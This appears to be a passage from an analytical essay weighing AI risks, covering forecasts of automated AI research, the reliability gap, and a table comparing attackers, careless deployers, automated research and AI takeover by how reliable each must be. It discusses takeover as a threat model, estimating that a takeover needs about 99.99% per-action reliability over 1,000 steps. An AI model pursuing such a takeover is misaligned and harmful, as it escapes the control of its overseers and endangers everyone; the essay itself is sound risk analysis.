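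Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasting model had assigned less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026. The February 2027 estimate therefore uses only a small, unusual share of the model's runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the main result.

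Their record so far is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's scenario of rapid AI progress, a figure later revised to about 75%. So they expected somewhat too much progress in 2025 and then, if METR's estimate is right, too little in 2026.

A more basic objection is that these trends mostly measure ability. *AI's Reliability Gap* criticises a widely used index of AI progress for counting success on single attempts, taking each model's best score and not measuring consistency. METR's index has a similar weakness, because most of its tests have clear goals and verifiable answers. The ability to judge which research is worth doing is harder to test. In the filtered forecasting model's median case, AI's research judgement matches a median researcher's in September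 2026, but the best AI model tested in *TASTE* agreed with experts' preferences much less often than another expert would.

Producing more code may not speed up research proportionally either. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study of 100,000 developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026), in which coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. If the same applies in a laboratory, experiments, computing power or human decisions could limit progress even when agents write nearly all the code.

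Still, unreliability is less of an obstacle to automated AI research than to an AI takeover. A laboratory can run 100 experiments and keep the best one, so a model that occasionally has an excellent idea may be worth more than one that never has a bad idea. Reliability matters most when the laboratory decides whether a new model is safe to use, because a mistake could affect everyone who later relies on that model.

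### Comparing the candidates

The main candidates differ in what has to go right, so no single reliability score can show which will become dangerous first:

| Candidate | Reliability needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Low when attempts are cheap and unnoticed; higher against a particular, alert victim | Real attacks and fraud with AI, usually still with some human direction |
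| Careless deployers | Enough to satisfy the deployer, perhaps 99% where society needs 99.99% | Repeated incidents affecting outsiders, mostly with small known losses |
| Automated AI research | Low per experiment if checks work; very high for checks on a new model's safety | Rapidly growing use of agents, with disputed forecasts of full automation |
| Takeover by AI | About 99.99% per action for 1,000 steps that must all work; perhaps 99% if most mistakes are survivable | No known case, and tests of long, open-ended work remain discouraging |

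Attackers are the most likely to use dangerously autonomous AI first, because they can profit from occasional success and either don't care about harming the victim or intend to. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI killing everyone. The same article mentions a much more urgent warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Amodei has better access to unreleased models than most critics do, but his warning is a forecast, while people are already using AI in attacks.

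Careless deployment is already happening too, and may cause more incidents than deliberate attacks because so many people use agents. The worst harm it could cause depends on what deployers connect the agents to. A single mistake by an agent that can operate a power station could do far more harm than one by an agent that can edit a wiki, even if both have the same error rate. Regulators can therefore reduce this danger by restricting what agents can access, even before anyone knows how reliable they are.

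AI research is further from causing direct harm than the other tasks, but it could affect all of them. A laboratory that makes agents ten times as reliable helps a company pay its suppliers, but it also lets an attacker succeed with fewer attempts and narrows the gap that Skorburg relies on by one nine. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible with today's agents would then need to reassess the risk from new agents that unreliable research systems had helped build.
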